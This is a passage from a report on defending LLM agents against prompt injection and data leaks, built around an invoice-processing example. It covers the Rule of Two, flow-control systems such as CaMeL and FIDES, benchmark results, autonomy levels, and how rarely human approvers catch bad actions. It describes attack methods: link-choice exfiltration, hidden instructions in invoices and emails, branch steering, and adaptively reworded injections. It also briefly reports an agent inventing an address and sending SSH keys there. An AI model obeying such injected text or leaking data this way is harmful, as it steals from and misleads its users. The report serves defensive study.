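An agent can also leak data by choosing between permitted links. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. Meta's travel assistant would need a similar restriction, because an agent that is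 barred from composing addresses can still send a message through the links it chooses.

### Deciding what is untrustworthy or sensitive

Databricks, a data platform company that has adopted the rule, tells developers to test for [A] by asking whether an outsider could have influenced any part of the data. By this test, even a company's own database can be untrusted if it contains customer feedback or support conversations. Databricks advises developers to trace data to its original source and check comments, metadata and attachments. The invoice agent's bank records are also untrusted because they contain payment references.

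Restricting an email agent to trusted senders gives only limited protection. Meta suggests that an agent could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trustworthy people, such as close friends. But a friend can forward a malicious message or lose control of an account, and Alhindi's test email came from a supplier's usual address.

Sensitivity is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. Meta's diagram lists private user data, company secrets, production settings and source code, but has no threshold. Databricks tells its customers to assume that [B] is usually present, since companies use its platform for their most valuable data. A developer who wants to launch an agent without supervision has an incentive to decide that [B] is absent. Someone outside the project could decide instead, by asking what would happen if the agent published everything it can read and changed everything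 it can write to.

### The appeal of a yes-or-no rule

The rule's defenders value it because developers can remember and apply it, even though these problems may make it seem less precise than a detailed score. Willison spent several years looking for clear ways to explain prompt injection to developers, and had the most success with the trifecta. A developer can answer its three questions at the design stage without estimating how often a model will follow an injection. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for one of the remaining 5%. If an agent has no way at all to send data out, the attacker can't steal data by trying more attacks.

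The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, presents the two-property limit in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a possible protection for higher-risk uses, but warns that it may make agents less useful. McKerchar goes further, arguing that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and take action, and that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much.

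OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits some features to restrict how data can leave. For example, browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads. It does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model, and OpenAI does not consider it necessary for most users.

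Databricks changes the rule more than it admits. It agrees that removing a property is the most effective protection, but argues that most agents need "some degree of all three" and recommends hardening each one instead. In its example, an agent reads social media posts alongside customer records. Databricks limits the agent to the records its current user may see, filters incoming text for injections and blocks unapproved network destinations. In a test on a few hundred known malicious prompts, adding filter models reduced successful attacks by more than 90%. These controls are sensible, but the agent still has all three properties, so the company must still rely on detection, which the rule's main benefit is to avoid.

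Anthropic has challenged the premise of the rule, which Meta intended to apply only until models could reliably detect and refuse injections. Anthropic commissioned a test of three of its models in Claude Code, its coding agent, with automated safety checks called auto mode turned on. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have titled its report "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the checks would catch a malicious software package presented as a normal step in running tests. The result is promising for Claude Code, but a company cannot assume it applies to an invoice agent with different tools and a different model.

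### Three redesigns of the invoice agent

The invoice agent breaks the rule because it has all three properties in every session and nobody supervises its emails or smaller payments. The company could redesign it in any of three ways, each restricting a different property.

| Property removed | New design | What the fake invoice could still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| [A] | A parser passes on only the supplier, invoice number, order number and total. The agent has no web search and sees no free text from outsiders in the records or notes. | Cause a payment to the real supplier, if the details match an order | Automatic handling of unusual invoices, questions and disputes |
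| [B] | The agent reads one invoice at a time and writes its details to a holding folder. It cannot open company records, send email or pay. | Put false details in the folder | Automatic checks and payments; the agent only does data entry |
| [C] | The agent reads invoices and records, then proposes payments and emails for an employee to approve. It has no web search or saved notes, and displays only plain text. | Mislead the employee | An employee's time on every invoice |

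Removing [A] probably suits this agent best, because most invoices contain the same few fields. The parser has to check those fields strictly, since an attacker could otherwise put instructions in the supplier's name. It should accept only names already in the vendor records, and only digits for the total.

Some emails need a model to interpret them. *L3M* (2026) describes a way to do this without exposing the main agent to the text. A separate model with no access to files or the network reads the untrusted text and answers one question. A program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". The text can pass at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information to the main agent per question, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. The company could use this reader to ask whether a supplier disputes a payment. A malicious email could cause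 a wrong answer but could not pass on a new account number.

Removing [B] is safe only if the company treats a single invoice as non-sensitive, because the agent could still leak that invoice in a query if it keeps its web search. Employees must also treat the holding folder as untrusted, because the agent fills it with text from strangers.

Removing [C] takes more employee time as more invoices arrive. If an employee needs two minutes to approve each one, 200 invoices a day would take almost seven hours, and a tired employee might still approve the fake one.

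The agent with narrower tools from earlier in the report is harder to classify. On a strict reading, it still has all three properties and breaks the rule. But it can pay and email only suppliers already in the vendor records, and Meta treats an email agent that writes only to trusted recipients as no longer having [C]. The company using the narrower agent could argue that its agent also complies. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether it does, even though both know that a stranger's email cannot change the account it pays.

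## Tracking where data may flow

Assessors who disagree about how the Rule of Two applies to an agent can avoid the dispute by tracing where data can flow instead of counting the agent's abilities. Supporters of this approach argue that risky abilities matter only if data can pass from one to the next, so a company should find the dangerous paths and have software block them. The agent can keep its tools, and the software refuses only the uses that would send data along those paths.

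### Sources, sinks and toxic flows

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a way to do harm. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a follow-up on a company restructuring and told the reader's "assistant tool" to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

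According to OpenAI, filters that look for malicious text usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. OpenAI therefore also checks the sink with a mechanism called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. Safe Url then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. This check does not depend on anyone recognising the email as an attack.

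Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, developed toxic-flow analysis, a method for finding such paths before an attack. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a channel that can send the data out. Every tool in the sequence may be working as its developer intended.

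The analysis starts with a graph of the orders in which an agent could use its tools. The analysis labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then lists and scores the tool sequences that would break security. Invariant Labs has added a preview of the method to its scanner for MCP servers.

An assessor can draw the same graph by hand for the original invoice agent. Each tool is a point, and an arrow runs from one tool to another if the first tool's output can influence a call to the second. Everything the model reads shares one context window, so every tool that brings in text has an arrow to every tool that acts. These are some of the worst paths.

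| Path | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Invoice email → payment | Money, if the model copies the account number |
| Invoice email → vendor records → outgoing email | The supplier list |
| Web page → bank records → web search | A bank balance, in the wording of a query |
| Payment reference → vendor records → outgoing email | The supplier list, for the price of a one-cent transfer |
| Invoice email → notes → payment | Payments in later sessions |

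The list shows which paths a planned fix would close. Removing web search, for example, closes the third path and leaves the other four open. But in a simple agent the list grows quickly as tools are added. Invariant Labs notes that an assessor has to consider every combination of tools, and seven tools have 128 combinations, before counting the orders in which the agent could call them. To shorten the list, the company has to remove arrows from the graph, and that takes software that controls which data can reach which call.

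### Labels and the rule for a tool call

Information-flow control is an established way to track where data may flow. Dorothy Denning set out its mathematical basis in 1976. In her model, every piece of data carries a label, and the labels form a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, connects Denning's model to current defences for agents and concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action, not only from the content of a message.

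Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the two kinds of label that agents most often need. A trust label is either trusted, $T$, or untrusted, $U$, with $T \sqsubseteq U$ because untrusted data is subject to more restrictions. A secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. If software derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ gets the combination, or join, of their labels:

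$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. To protect secrecy, only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Suppose only the accounts department and supplier A may read A's prices, and only the accounts department and supplier B may read B's. Then only the accounts department may read a comparison of the two. The secrecy rule does not account for combinations that are more sensitive than their parts, such as the clinic and travel invoices described earlier.

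Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy. Let $\ell$ be the label of the decision to make the call and $\ell_i$ the label of argument $i$. Let $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ be the most restrictive labels that the policy accepts for each. The call may proceed only if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

Otherwise the harness blocks the call or asks a person. Kolluri and colleagues find that two policies are enough for most practical cases. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted decision and trusted values for its sensitive arguments. A call that sends data out may also proceed if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

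For the invoice agent, the policy could label the account numbers in the vendor records as trusted, since employees have checked them, and everything in an email as untrusted.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 940 euros to the account in the attachment | Blocked | The account number is untrusted |
| Pay 940 euros to the account in the vendor records | Allowed | The account number is trusted, and the policy accepts an untrusted amount up to 1,000 euros |
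| Email the supplier list to the "auditor" | Blocked | The auditor may not read the vendor records |
| Email a supplier a question about its own invoice | Allowed | The supplier may read its own invoice |
| Save the attachment's account number as a note | Allowed | The note keeps its untrusted label, so the agent cannot use the number for a payment the next day |

These results depend on the harness tracking a separate label for each value, which it does not do in a simple agent. Once the attachment is in the context window, it may have influenced anything the model produces, so the harness has to treat every later call and argument as untrusted. It would then block even the payment to the correct account, and the agent could not pay anyone. Flow control is therefore useful only if the model that chooses the calls never reads the attachment.

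### A planner that never reads the email

Simon Willison proposed such a design, known as the dual-model or dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. It uses a planning model that sees only trusted text and can request tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

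This protects the choice of tools but not the data the tools receive. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an attacker may still manipulate the values in a correctly chosen call. If the quarantined model takes the account number from the fake invoice, the planning model will pass it to the payment tool without seeing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by adding labels. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against the policy before a call. For the invoice agent, the program might look like this:

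```
for invoice in unread_invoices():
    supplier = match_sender(invoice.sender_address)
    record = read_vendor_record(supplier)
    total = ask_quarantined_model("Total due?", invoice.text)
    number = ask_quarantined_model("Invoice number?", invoice.text)
    if not already_paid(supplier, number):
        schedule_payment(record.account, total)
```

The planning model writes the program before the agent opens any invoice, so the hidden passage cannot add a line to it. The labels depend on the second line. A tool's result usually inherits the labels of its arguments. If the quarantined model had read the supplier's name from the invoice, both the name and the vendor record found under it would be untrusted, and the interpreter would block the payment. The program uses the sender's address instead, because mail servers can authenticate it.

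*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context more restricted, so the planning model still receives trusted results directly. The planning model can also open a variable that holds untrusted text, but the whole context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks many later tool calls.

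FIDES reduces the need to open variables by limiting the form of the quarantined model's answers. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if there is one.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. The planning model has the quarantined model check for a meeting request, and FIDES permits only "true" or "false" as the answer.
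3. The planning model opens this one answer.
4. If it is "true", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable, unopened, to the calendar tool.

The label on an answer includes its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted "true" where it would reject untrusted text. A malicious email could then at most make the answer wrong, as with the yes-or-no reader suggested earlier for the invoice agent.

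### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. Its four simulated applications (workspace, travel, banking and Slack) contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 36 attacker goals. A security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

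Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An undefended agent carried out 152 of the attacker's requests. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. A simple agent with labels and policy checks, but without hidden variables, also carried out none, so the labels and checks provided the security. The hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

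| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policy only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four applications fell from 84% to 42% with labels alone and to 50% with FIDES. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

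CaMeL had a smaller drop in completed tasks in its own test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and stopped every attack it was designed to stop. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. That test used a stronger model, o3, so the smaller drop does not show that CaMeL is more useful than FIDES.

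FIDES's result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. This is a fair test of whether the software enforces its rule, but a company has to label its data without knowing which attacks it will face.

AgentDojo's attacks also stay the same whatever the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and specially trained models once looked equally strong against fixed attacks, until attackers who adapted to them broke most of twelve such defences more than 90% of the time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on whether it had worked. The rewritten injections succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, a filter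 that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL remained the most effective defence overall, because rewording an email does not change its label, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the plan depends on text that the planning model is not supposed to read. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it works. Its own benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require such changes and include legitimate instructions along the way, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. On this benchmark, CaMeL let no attack through but completed no tasks with any model.

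That result rules CaMeL out for a general assistant. It matters less for the invoice agent, which follows the same steps for nearly every invoice and could pass the exceptions to an employee.

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to keep most of the security of a fixed plan while letting the agent read everything and choose its steps freely. Their system checks only where sensitive values come from.

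1. Before deployment, developers list the tools that change something and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm. Each argument gets a default rule, such as accepting values only from the user's request.
2. For each task, a separate model reads only the request and other trusted information, and adjusts the rules. If the user asks the agent to use an address from Alice's email, Alice becomes an accepted source for that address.
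3. While the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text from evidence such as a verified sender address. It ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before a call, the software checks that each guarded value appears whole in an accepted text. A trusted mention of "notevil.com" does not authorise "evil.com".

In the invoice agent, the rule would accept account numbers only from the vendor records. The hidden passage could still mislead the model, but the software would reject the attacker's number.

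ROPE kept attack success between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models on AgentDyn, and agents using it completed up to 84% as many tasks as undefended agents. The table shows task completion without attacks for GPT-4o-mini. When that model had no defence, 49.6% of attacks succeeded.

| Defence | What it relies on | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46.7 |
| ROPE | The origin of sensitive values | 36.7 |
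| DRIFT | A plan made from the user's request | 18.3 |
| PFI | Hiding untrusted data from the planning model | 15.0 |
| Progent | A policy on tools and arguments | 6.7 |
| CaMeL | A fixed program with labelled values | 0 |

Hiding data can even cause a leak when there is no attacker. In one task, a user asked the agent to send some SSH keys, which control access to computers, to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address from the model, so the model made one up and sent the keys there.

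ROPE has the best combination of results so far, but several of its researchers also worked on AgentDyn and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be valuable. ROPE guarantees only that a guarded value appears in an accepted source, not that the agent is using it correctly. A manipulated invoice agent could still send supplier A's money to supplier B, since both account numbers are in the vendor records. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict each payment to the account of the supplier whose invoice is open. ROPE also rejects correct values that appear in no accepted text, such as a sum the agent calculated from two trusted figures.

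### Labels that spread and labels that miss

Cautious labels tend to spread. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a system that tracks secrets inside the computer's operating system. If a command reads a password file and passes its output to the agent, the system marks the agent and every command it starts for the rest of the session. This is sensible, because the model could copy a password into any of them. But a fixed rule then no longer allows uploads to approved destinations automatically. A language model has to judge each one instead, and an attacker might influence its judgement.

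Tracking influence more precisely would slow the spread. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which compares wording and meaning to estimate which sources affected a call. In 400 test scenarios it scored 0.928 on F1, which combines the share of real flows a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. FIDES scored 0.522. The scenarios come from the same paper and cover the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find. NeuroTaint can help an auditor but cannot stop a payment, because it examines a session only after the session has ended.

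Labels can also fail to show that untrusted data affected which steps a program runs. In the program for the invoice agent, the untrusted invoice number determines whether the payment line runs. The account number keeps its trusted label, so the payment passes the check even though a stranger influenced whether it happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this branch steering. It also notes that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

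*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes, using machine-checked definitions, that labels which follow data but ignore branches do not protect every plan. It also finds that refusals can leak private information to an attacker who sees the blocked request and its arguments. Seeing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless.

CaMeL also has a strict mode that labels branches. But in the invoice program, strict mode would label the decision to pay as untrusted, so the policy would block every payment. For this reason, Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee for FIDES. They argue that the stronger one would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

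### Wrong labels and false content

The guarantees also depend on people setting the labels and policies correctly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems normally trust whatever the user types, so a stranger's text is labeled as trusted if the user pastes it in. The deployed version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. ROPE's proof holds only if the list of dangerous tools and arguments is complete. ROPE's researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 draft the list and then reviewed it themselves. Such a review is manageable for an agent with seven fixed tools, but a company whose agents load tools from outside MCP servers would have to repeat it whenever a tool changed.

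Data can be correctly labeled and still be false. Kim and colleagues distinguish injected instructions from injected data, such as a false payment value supplied by an attacker. An inflated total on a dishonest supplier's invoice is one example. If an employee copies an attacker's account number from a forged letter into the vendor records, that number becomes a trusted value.

People who read an agent's output can be misled in the same way. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver as usual. A stricter policy could require the text of every message to be trusted, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of outside email. Ma and colleagues place harm from misleading replies outside ROPE's scope, because a reply involves no tool call that the software could check.

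### Planning to need fewer approvals

The drop in completed tasks may overstate how much flow control reduces an agent's usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues object that most tests compare a defended agent working alone with an undefended agent that may do anything. In practice, companies rarely give undefended agents that much freedom. Coding assistants, for example, often ask the user before every consequential action. Flow control can reduce these requests because the harness needs to ask only about calls that break the policy.

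Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. Before opening a variable with untrusted text, the model has to state why this is necessary and which calls it expects to make afterwards. The choice of plan matters because the permissions a task requires depend on how the agent decides to do it, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues. To find out whether a supplier disputes a payment, the invoice agent could open the supplier's email, after which every payment would need approval. It could instead get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and continue to pay invoices without approval.

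Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any human approval, using the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (%) |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3 |
| Labels and policy only | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 |

With another model, o4-mini, and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks compared with 75.7% for FIDES, but needed about half as many approvals. On WASP, a benchmark of web browsing tasks, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Those tasks were easy to protect because the agent does not need to read what strangers have written in order to post a comment or upvote a post.

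Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but more then depends on a single decision. An employee who endorsed the fake invoice would also endorse the passage that only the model can see, and the agent could then use the attacker's account number without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice and stop a malicious action, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work. For endorsement to be safe, the screen would at least have to show the employee all the text the model will receive.

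## Deciding how much an agent may do without approval

Flow control still leaves some tool calls for a person to approve, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that this person would stop a malicious one. Another approach makes that approval the main safeguard, so an agent may have wide reach as long as someone else must approve any action with serious effects. Companies already do this with employees when they let a junior clerk prepare any payment but require a manager to sign the large ones. The company does not have to predict every tool, record and route the agent will need, but the approach fails if whoever gives approval does not properly review the requests.

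### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A clerk opens each invoice and asks the agent to find the supplier |
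| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputes while the agent checks totals |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks which of two orders an invoice belongs to |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs consent | The agent asks only about large payments |
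| 5 | Observer | The user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and request stay the same across levels, and only the user's role changes. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report. A strong model can therefore work at a low level, and a weak one can work at a high level if its task is simple. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take, whereas AWS's matrix raises the two together. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy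 and a narrow range of actions.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these levels to rate companies' in-house agents, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. IMDA uses a four-level version.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent completed enough of its tasks.

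This test suits a buyer who wants to know how much help an agent needs better than it suits a security assessor. An unreliable invoice agent that needed a clerk's advice to finish its work would receive a low level, even if it could pay a stranger on its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that suits the assessor better. At level A2, an agent needs approval for every action with serious consequences, and at A3 it may take such actions alone within set limits. The invoice agent is at A3 because it can pay small invoices alone, no matter how often it consults a clerk about other things.

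### What an agent can do before the next decision

OpenAI replaces levels with three quantities, which an assessor can work out for a particular agent.

- The *reachable surface* is everything within the agent's reach: what it can open, what it can do and where it can send things.
- The *effective blast radius* is the blast radius in the sense used so far, the harm that enforced controls leave possible.
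- The *maximum completed effect* is the worst result the agent can bring about before a person or a separate check has to decide.

The original invoice agent can reach the mailbox, all 800 supplier records, the bank records and its own notes. It can send text to any email address and money to any bank account.

Its maximum completed effect looks like 1,000 euros, the largest payment it can make without approval. But the limit applies to each payment separately, so the total depends on how many payments the agent can make before anyone looks. Let $L$ be the limit per payment, $T$ the time until someone looks, $t$ the time each payment takes and $B$ the money in the account. The most the agent can pay out is

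$$\min\Big(B,\; L \cdot \frac{T}{t}\Big)$$

Suppose the agent starts at six in the morning, makes a 1,000-euro payment every ten seconds, and an employee checks the bank account at nine. The agent could make 1,080 payments in those three hours, worth 1.08 million euros. If the account held 400,000 euros, it would be empty after about 67 minutes. The bank might notice sooner, but the company does not control the bank's checks. If the employee checked after half an hour instead, the loss would be limited to 180,000 euros. Before anyone checked, the agent could also email the whole supplier list to a stranger, which takes one call and needs no approval.

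The blast radius is even larger than the maximum completed effect because it includes harmful actions that people would approve. A fraudulent payment of 5,400 euros is outside the maximum completed effect, since an employee has to approve it, but it belongs in the blast radius if the employee would do so. The two quantities are closer when approvers catch more bad requests, so the case for relying on approval depends on how often they catch them.

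### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has figures for Claude Code from a period when the product asked for approval by default. In the median turn, the agent worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

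Users also required fewer approvals as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

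That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer's assistant, but it offers little protection against theft. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and a leak can be over before anyone intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The fake-invoice attack could finish within that limit because it needs only six calls: open the email, look up the vendor and bank records, send the list, schedule the payment and save the note.

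Many users skip some or all approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

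### Whether people catch a bad action

Users who saw permission requests in Claude Code approved 97% of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone says little about whether users would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

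Anthropic published this result to justify replacing approvals with its own automated reviewer. The testers also had no files of their own to protect, so people may be more careful at work. Low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent has been hijacked. The researchers recruited 303 people, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. An attack had compromised the agent in every task. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. The researchers did not mention security beforehand, and afterwards asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

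With a one-time disclaimer at the start, only 8.6% of people noticed the attack, even counting those who answered "unsure", and only 2.7% could describe it. The share who noticed rose to 20% with a reminder beside every response, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the improvement is less certain than the low starting point. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Technical expertise did not help, and some people who missed an attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more.

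People also miss ordinary errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

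In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to approve or block each action, and blocked about 60% of the actions that overreached.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught |
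|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A hijacked agent, with only a disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 39% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the task, described in plain language | 60% |

The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but two differences probably explain much of the range. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers read commands. Also, more than one in three actions in Yan's study were bad, while bad actions were very rare in Anthropic's. An employee who approves the invoice agent's payments might see one fraudulent request in several months, which is closer to the rate in Anthropic's test.

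*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31, the request did not explain what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

### Asking less often and explaining more

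If people stop paying attention after many approval requests, an agent should make fewer of them. IMDA recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints: high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments or permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, the interface other companies use to build on Claude, are irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask about once every 125 actions. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and the share would be much higher for agents that send emails and make payments, like the invoice agent.

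People also seem to judge a whole plan more critically than a single step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this is weak evidence about security. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight early, by setting limits and planning with the agent. But a plan protects against injections only if software stops the agent from deviating from it, because the agent reads the injected text after the user has approved the plan.

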